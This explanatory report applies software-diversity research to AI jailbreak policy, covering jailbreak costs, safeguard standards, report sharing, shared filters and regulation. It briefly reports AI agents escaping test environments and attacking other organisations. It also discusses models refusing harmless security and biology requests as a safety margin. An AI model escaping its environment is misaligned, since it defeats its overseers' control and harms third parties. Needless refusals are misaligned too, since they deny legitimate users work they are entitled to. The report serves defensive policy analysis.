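### Flaws that operating systems share

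Different operating systems may have less in common than 27 programs written to one specification. In *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance*, Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2013) used 18 years of entries in the US government's National Vulnerability Database to count the flaws that affected more than one of 11 operating systems. They wanted to help engineers who run copies of a service on different systems so that the service survives when an intruder takes over a few copies.

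Several combinations of systems had few flaws in common. Hernandez-Castro and Rossman report that the study covered 2,270 flaws, and that the best set of four systems was OpenBSD, Debian, Solaris and Windows 2003. That set remained the best whichever type of flaw mattered most to the user. The result shows that choosing systems carefully can greatly reduce overlap, but an arbitrary set of four might not. The study also covered only reported flaws, and unreported flaws could overlap more or less.

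Hernandez-Castro and Rossman also cite an analysis of more than 6,000 flaws published in 2007. When the same application ran on several operating systems, its different versions had the same flaw more than 80 percent of the time, but in most cases the attack code had to be different. An unchanged attack could therefore fail on another version even though an attacker willing to adapt it could still exploit the same flaw. Low transfer between AI models, too, may show only that attacks have to be tailored, not that tailoring them takes much work.

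### How much diversity is enough

Neti, Somayaji and Locasto, in *Software diversity*, a 2012 paper, use a simple model in which each of *n* computers has *k* flaws out of *m* possible ones. If the flaws are evenly spread, an attack on one flaw compromises

*n × k ÷ m*

computers. With 1,000 computers, three flaws each and 30 possible flaws, one attack compromises 100. If all the computers have the same three flaws, it compromises all 1,000. To keep the damage to ten computers, there would have to be 300 possible flaws, so a second or third brand of software doesn't achieve much. Neti and colleagues suspect that every computer's software may have to behave uniquely. They assume that all flaws are equally hard to find and all computers equally valuable, which suits mass attacks on home computers better than attacks on a chosen victim.

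Market shares can also be turned into an effective number of systems, a measure that Hernandez-Castro and Rossman borrow from ecology. If *w* is each system's share of users, the effective number is

*e<sup>−Σ w ln w</sup>*

Three equally popular systems count as three effective systems. In June 2013, Windows ran on 91.5 percent of desktop computers, Mac systems on 7.2 percent and Linux on 1.3 percent, which amounts to only 1.39 effective systems. Treating every version of each system as unrelated raises the figure to 3.97, but the versions share so much code that the lower number is probably closer to the truth. This measure is useful for attacks on many targets, but not for misuse for which any one model will do, because market share hardly matters there.

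Even when diversity is worth having, users may not create it. Neti and colleagues imagine two computer owners who run the same flawed software. Each would be safer if one of them switched, but would rather the other one did. If *c* is the cost of sharing a flaw and *w* is now the cost of switching, and switching is cheaper, each owner in a balanced mixed strategy stays with probability

*(c + w) ÷ 2c*

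If sharing the same software costs an owner $1,000 and switching costs $400, each owner keeps their current software 70 percent of the time. Both stay or both switch 58 percent of the time, and so end up with the same software. Without some coordination, the owners get less diversity than they would like.

Shared flaws also make repairs slower. Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management*, model broken computers as a queue for repair. Suppose one technician needs an hour for each computer. If ten computers fail on different days, they are out of use for ten hours in total. If they all fail at once, the last is out of use for ten hours and the total is 55. Chen, Kataria and Krishnan conclude that a firm that considers only the convenience of compatible software will buy too much of the same software. It has to weigh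 diversity against spending on prevention and repair staff.

### Weak variants

Diversity can also make a network less secure on average. Chen, Garcia-Lebron and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity*, simulated attacks on a company network of 2,003 computers. In one experiment, where the attacker could exploit every flaw, 36.9 percent of applications were compromised when all the computers ran an operating system with a 20 percent chance of being vulnerable. When about half the computers switched to a system with a 40 percent chance, the share rose to 45.1 percent. In a similar test with browsers, adding a better one reduced the share from 40.8 to 38.9 percent.

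In the simulations, using ten equally good versions of each program instead of one hardly changed the average damage as long as the attacker could still exploit every flaw, but the attacker needed almost ten times as many exploits. When the attacker was limited to two exploits per program, going from one version to ten still made little difference to the damage, because the ten versions had only about two flaws between them. Beyond ten, more versions did reduce the damage, though each additional one helped less.

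Correlated flaws made attacks cheaper and increased the damage when the attacker had only some of the exploits. They made no difference to an attacker who already had all the exploits. As the attacker acquired more exploits, the damage rose in jumps with monoculture and gradually with diverse software.

Chen and colleagues used an invented network, so their percentages are useful mainly for comparing arrangements. The direction of their result is still easy to believe, because moving half the computers to worse software should make the average computer less safe.

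Changing the software over time is another form of diversity. In simulations, Chen, Cam and Xu (2021, *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Dynamic Network Diversity*) found that changing it on a fixed schedule helped only if the defender did so often and on much of the network, which is expensive. Changing it in response to detected attacks was much more effective in most cases. Providers of hosted AI models can do something similar by fixing jailbreaks they notice.

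### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, a shared software fault disabled millions of computers without an attack. The security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon protection software. The file made Falcon try to read a 21st input value when the software supplied only 20, and the computers crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers that had received it couldn't restart until someone repaired them by hand.

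Microsoft estimated that the failure affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1 percent of all Windows computers, yet it grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. Falcon ran on a small share of all computers, but many of its customers were large organisations that other people depended on, so an analyst who looked only at total market share would have badly underestimated the risk.

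Mac and Linux computers kept working, as Geer and colleagues would have predicted. Their 50 percent limit might not have protected an individual airline, though, because it applied to a whole industry, and one company could still have used Windows throughout. The flaw was also in a product companies had bought for protection. If many AI services relied on one outside filter, a bad update to it could likewise stop them all, even if they used different models.

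Architecture & Governance's *Software Monocultures* acknowledges that companies that had standardised on Windows and CrowdStrike went completely offline, but defends uniformity because it makes unusual behaviour easier to spot. That helps against intruders, but it did not help in this outage because the computers all behaved in the same unusual way. A company can keep uniform software and still limit this kind of failure by updating a few computers first. If the faulty file had reached only 1 percent of the affected machines before someone stopped it, 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.

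### Applying the record to AI models

Worms and outages are good evidence about attacks on many targets and about service failures, but not about misuse that needs only one vulnerable model. The software evidence about weak variants and correlation, however, does apply to such misuse.

Suppose a strong system has a 20 percent chance of being vulnerable to an attack and a weak one has a 40 percent chance, independently. Half the users could move from the strong system to the weak one:

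| | Everyone uses the strong system | Everyone uses the weak system | Half use each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of users exposed | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Chance that all users are exposed | 20% | 40% | 8% |
| Chance that at least one system is vulnerable | 20% | 40% | 52% |

A government worried about a total shutdown is safest with the mixture, even though the average user is worse off than with the strong system alone. For any-one misuse, where an attacker needs only one success, the mixture is worse than giving everybody the weak system. The simulations measured average damage, so they understate how much a weak variant matters to such an attacker.

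The programming experiments show that analysts shouldn't assume failures are independent just because different people, or different companies' models, did the work. But the tenfold excess of joint failures doesn't apply to jailbreaks, which succeed far more often than those programs failed. If jailbreaks work on each of two models 10 percent of the time, they work on both 1 percent of the time when the models fail independently. A tenfold excess would raise that to 10 percent, which would mean the models always failed together.

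How precisely an analyst needs to know *r* depends on the threat. In the five-model example, raising *r* from 0 to 0.009 lowers the chance that at least one model yields from 41.0 to 40.7 percent, but raises the chance that all five yield from 0.001 to 0.09 percent. A rough value of *r* is therefore often enough when misuse requires only one model to yield, but an estimate of simultaneous failure can be wrong by a factor of about 90 because of a correlation too small for most tests to detect.

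## Choosing measures that raise the cost of misuse

Providers and governments can change many of the inputs to these estimates. A measure against misuse helps most if it raises the lowest cost of breaking any model good enough for the attacker's task. It may also raise the cost of tailoring an attack to the next model, change how often models fail together, or turn away honest users.

Take FAR.AI's July 2026 prices for a chemical jailbreak, and suppose that all four models are good enough for the task:

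| Who improves | Lowest price to break a model |
|---|---|
| Nobody | $102 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI become ten times harder to break | $102 |
| Only Google matches the strongest models | $102 |
| Only SpaceXAI matches the strongest models | $307 |
| Google and SpaceXAI both match them | over $14,200 |

If Google alone improved its defences, the cost of misuse would not rise, and if SpaceXAI alone did, it would only triple. If both did, it would rise about 140-fold. Each company therefore has some excuse to wait for the other, which a common standard removes.

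### A minimum standard for every provider

FAR.AI published such a standard, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, with its test results. Under Timm and colleagues' definition, a provider must use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with a cyberattack or a weapon of mass casualties. The standard lists the 67 attack techniques and the ways to combine them, and lets the provider choose the defences. Other companies' models already withstand these attacks in daily use, so a provider that fails can't argue that the standard is impossible to meet.

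The standard is designed to put no pressure on the best providers, because their previous models already withstood the same attacks. All the new spending would fall on companies whose models are cheap to break, so it would raise the cost of breaking the cheapest model.

FAR.AI expects the cost of adopting safeguards to be low because the methods are public. That may be too optimistic, since Timm and colleagues also say that the strongest safeguards took more than a year of repeated improvement. Anthropic introduced its filters in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced its layered defences in July 2025. A developer starting now can copy the designs but still has to hire people who can make them work without refusing too many legitimate requests.

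A model can meet the standard and still be breakable, because version 1.0 leaves out adaptive attacks. AISI published a powerful automated attack of this kind in February 2026. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that AISI developed a jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 within hours and extended it to long agent tasks within days. If every model met the standard, beginners and most petty criminals would find misuse much harder, but a team like AISI's would still be able to break the models.

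The testing has gaps too. FAR.AI tested conversations, not agents, and ran most models at or near their highest reasoning setting, which generally makes them harder to jailbreak. A government that adopts the standard should also test the weakest setting on sale, because an attacker can choose it. The 75 percent threshold for a universal jailbreak also excludes one that works on 70 percent of requests, even though an attacker could use it to get most of their questions answered.

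The standard is also voluntary. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments make it a condition of public contracts. This would work on companies that want these contracts, but much less well on a foreign developer that gives its model away.

A floor is still needed, as it was in July. In Gray Swan's public attack competition in November 2026, attempts succeeded 0.3 percent of the time against the strongest of 24 models and 11.4 percent of the time against the weakest, a 38-fold difference.

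### Sharing reports of jailbreaks

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes through which researchers can report ways to get a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. The company must accept the researcher, who must also sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks it has already fixed. Neither company's agreement clearly allows a researcher to warn another company whose model has the same weakness.

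Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says such problems need long-term work by several disciplines, and it relies on the feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found no way to describe a method of attack. They also dispute Google's reasoning, since some techniques can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Fear of lawsuits may be another reason for the exclusions, because a written report can later help prove that a company knew about a danger.

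Anthropic's channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is much more open. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a non-disclosure agreement and can also tell other affected companies, though Anthropic doesn't pay for reports. The company set up the channel after the US government forced the model offline, which suggests that outside pressure can get companies to open such channels.

Barton-Cooper and Gleve want all providers to accept reports throughout the year, publish how they grade them, share reports regularly, and let researchers inform governments and other affected companies. Under their proposal, an independent clearinghouse would later receive each report, notify every affected company at once, allow a limited time for repairs, and then publish statistics such as how long each company took. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has done this for ordinary software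 since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but the tool depends on the companies' cooperation.

CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency handle jailbreak reports for the US government. They would reproduce each attack and try it on other companies' models. This would speed up repairs and show which attacks work on which models. Analysts need that data to estimate *r*, and hardly anyone outside the companies can compile it today.

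The companies already have one private channel, the Frontier Model Forum. Its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* explains that members may exchange information about jailbreaks, threats such as suspected attackers, and dangerous capabilities, but may use it only for safety and security. The Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and that the Forum plans a trial with outside companies.

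SpaceXAI, whose model was the cheapest to break, is not a member of the Forum, and neither are the Chinese developers of the leading open-weight models. But membership does not guarantee good safeguards, since Google DeepMind is a member and its model was the second cheapest to break. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel, which would show whether the problem is what members share or what they do with it.

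To see what sharing could achieve, suppose one jailbreak works unchanged on four models. The attacker uses one model at a time, and each provider takes five months on average to notice and fix the weakness.

| Arrangement | Time the jailbreak stays useful | Cost per month of use, if it cost $14,200 |
|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 20 months | $710 |
| Three of the four providers share | 10 months | $1,420 |
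| All four share | 5 months | $2,840 |

The provider outside the arrangement doubles the time the attacker has, because the attacker can move there after the other three have fixed the weakness. Sharing reports does less against someone who tailors each attack, unless the reports describe the underlying method well enough for providers to block its variants. Sharing places very little burden on honest users. The main danger is that a collection of working jailbreaks could leak, so whoever keeps it needs excellent security.

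### One filter for the whole industry

Providers could go further and all use the same filter. A provider with weak safeguards would get a good one immediately, and the industry would pay to develop it only once. But anyone who found a way past the filter would have bypassed one layer of defence on every model.

Suppose each of five models, without a filter, yields to half of all attacks, independently of the others. Any filter misses 10 percent of attacks and wrongly refuses 10 percent of a security specialist's requests. The choice is between five filters that make unrelated mistakes and one shared filter:

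| Outcome | Five separate filters | One shared filter |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model helps the attacker | 22.6% | 9.7% |
| All five models yield to the same attack | 0.00003% | 0.3% |
| All five refuse the same honest request | 0.001% | 10% |

For any-one misuse, the shared filter is clearly better. It could miss 23 percent of attacks and still do as well as five separate filters that each miss 10 percent. That margin allows for some extra effort by attackers, who would try harder to break a filter that guards every model.

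For many-target attacks, the shared filter is worse, since a simultaneous failure becomes 10,000 times as likely. It also hurts honest users, because if one model mistakenly refuses a hospital's security team, the others will too. Variety would let the team look for a model that complies, though it lets attackers do the same.

A shared filter also faces practical objections. If companies can download it, attackers can too, and they can practise on it without anyone noticing. If one organisation runs it for everybody, that organisation sees requests from every company's customers, and one faulty update could cause an outage like CrowdStrike's.

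A provider that already has a better filter should keep it and add the shared one as another layer. For AI agents, where simultaneous failure is the greater worry, sharing the training examples is probably wiser than sharing the filter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's clearinghouse would host such data. Chang and colleagues found in an experiment that separate training runs on identical data produced models with noticeably different weaknesses. This gives some reason to hope that filters trained separately on the same examples would not all fail together.

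### Limiting who can use the most capable models

Filters block legitimate requests partly because they can't identify the user. Anthropic says Fable 5 blocks many harmless cyber requests as a "safety margin" around dangerous ones, and that this margin is larger than for earlier models. Fable 5 also blocks routine professional security work, such as testing a client's network by breaking into it. Anthropic expects to keep these blocks until it has better ways to give access only to people it knows are trustworthy.

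Biologists have proposed a similar division. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test with 542 prompts in three tiers: topics that models should restrict, risky topics that verified researchers should be able to discuss, and ordinary biology that should be open to everyone. The test also shows how much a provider can change a model's behaviour after release. In early November 2026, the share of harmless prompts that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37 to 57 percent.

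Verified access raises the attacker's costs only if verified accounts are hard to steal. Suppose a jailbreak of the public version costs $15,000, but a criminal can buy a verified researcher's login for $500. If that account has few safeguards, misusing the model now costs $500. Verified users therefore need stronger login protection and closer monitoring than the public.

Closer monitoring also raises the main privacy objection. Users have to hand over identity documents, which may be stolen, and let the provider watch sensitive work. Students, small companies and researchers in poorer countries are the most likely to fail the checks. A provider that decides who may use its best model can also favour its business partners or shut out potential competitors. Publishing the criteria and letting applicants appeal to an outside body would reduce this danger.

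In a staged release, trusted defenders get a model before the public does, which gives them time to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. But if the public version has weak safeguards, the delay only postpones misuse.

### Faster fixes

An attacker has to pay again after each fix, so jailbreaks at $206 each cost $412 a year if each one lasts six months and $10,712 a year if the provider fixes them every week. Weekly fixes can therefore make a model unattractive to a small reseller even when each jailbreak is cheap.

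Fixes made after a model's release do nothing about an answer an attacker already has. Someone who wants one set of instructions for a weapon needs the jailbreak to work for only an afternoon, so fixes made before release are the most valuable.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives an example. SecureBio received access on October 26, 2026, and found that an early version of the model, with its outer biology filters switched off, rarely refused requests about evading biological screening. SecureBio reported its first findings on October 30. On November 6, OpenAI supplied updated versions, one of which refused every such request even without the filters. OpenAI released the model on November 17. The versions with full safeguards had refused throughout, so testing only the finished product would have missed the weakness in the model's own refusals.

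DeepSeek's record is much worse. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a published jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Low-skill attacks on the new model succeeded 98 to 100 percent of the time in every domain tested.

### Following an attacker from one provider to the next

In the earlier five-provider example, a patient attacker succeeded 89 percent of the time when each provider banned people separately, and 36 percent when one ban applied everywhere. A milder option is for providers to warn each other and decide for themselves whether to ban. If a warning raised the chance of detection at the remaining four providers from 20 to 50 percent per failed attempt, the attacker would succeed 71 percent of the time, a drop about a third as large as the one from a universal ban.

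The milder version may still be the better choice because providers will sometimes ban the wrong people. If 100 million people use these services and a provider wrongly bans one in 100,000, a universal ban would shut 1,000 people out of every leading model. Providers can limit the harm by sharing payment details and signs of an attack instead of conversations, by deleting warnings after a fixed period, and by letting people appeal.

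Competition is a harder problem because AI companies can use the same information-sharing channel against criminals and commercial rivals. Ghaffary and Eastland (2026) report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are using the Frontier Model Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that extract results from their models, though the companies may have good security reasons for this. A competition authority could reasonably ask to inspect what they exchange, while also giving them clear permission to share warnings about attackers, since the Forum says that legal uncertainty discourages sharing.

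### When a comparable open-weight model exists

None of these measures does much to raise the minimum cost of misuse once an attacker can download a model that works equally well for the task. They can still delay attackers who lack the skill to switch to that model, and they protect the users of hosted agents.

How much these measures reduce misuse depends on how soon they are in place. If a hosted model has a six-month lead, a measure that is ready on release day works for six months, while one that takes five months to negotiate works for only one month. Standing arrangements that cover every new model are therefore more useful than a separate response designed for each one.

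Limits on access should also end when they no longer prevent anything. Anthropic partly follows this rule. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding software flaws that other widely available models can't find, but sees a benefit in letting it find the rest. Its draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks, from 0 to 4, works the same way. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw would have been serious before anyone knew of the flaw, but would score 0 today because every security scanner detects it.

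Discounting a jailbreak because the same help is available elsewhere is sensible when the alternative is a scanner or an open-weight model, but risky when it is another company's badly protected model. Two providers could each dismiss a jailbreak because the other's model gives the same help, and neither would fix it. An analyst should use as the baseline the help that would remain available if every hosted provider met the minimum standard.

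After an open-weight model has caught up, money is usually better spent protecting the targets of attacks. CNAS recommends that governments help strengthen the computer systems that a newly available capability threatens.

### The law in late 2026

The European Union has the strongest powers in force. Its AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce that requirement since August 2, 2026. The Commission can demand information, examine a model, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026). The Commission prefers to start with technical discussions.

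A voluntary Code of Practice describes how to comply. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety chapter a minimum standard that may influence expectations worldwide.

The first major test of these powers may concern the behaviour of AI agents rather than jailbreaks. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. As of December 6, the Commission had only requested information. These two companies' models did best against FAR.AI's jailbreaks, so the investigations would put no direct pressure on the providers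 whose models are easiest to jailbreak.

American policy has been less predictable. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June 2026 because the Commerce Department's export controls barred all foreign nationals from using it, wherever they lived. Anthropic disputed the severity of the reported jailbreak. The government later lifted the controls, and Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic promised designated government partners more early access to future models. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. An October analysis in Lawfare argued that the result is, in practice, a licensing system.

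Congress has not passed a law on the subject. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals, all of which would let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start, several times as long as closed models' current lead over open-weight ones. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would not set binding federal safety standards.

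### An order of work

An analyst who advises a provider could proceed as follows:

1. List the harmful tasks that the provider's model does better than any open-weight model. Expensive safeguards belong there first.
2. For each task, check whether the model is the cheapest adequate one to break, using its weakest setting on sale. If it is, bring it up to the minimum standard before doing anything else.
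3. If a competitor's model is cheaper to break, compare the value of another layer with the value of helping that competitor, for example by publishing a filter design.
4. Open a reporting channel and measure the time from each report to a working fix.
5. Count refusals separately for security staff and biologists, and offer verified access where the losses are large.

For a government, the order is different:

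1. Have a public body test the same attacks on all the leading models, including open-weight ones, and record the result for every pair of attack and model.
2. Find the cheapest adequate model for each serious harm, and work out whether regulation or public contracts can influence its developer.
3. Set a minimum standard, and give companies legal protection for sharing jailbreak reports.
4. Restrict access only to capabilities that no open-weight model offers, and review each restriction every few months.
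5. Where an open-weight model already does the job, spend the money on protecting the likely victims.
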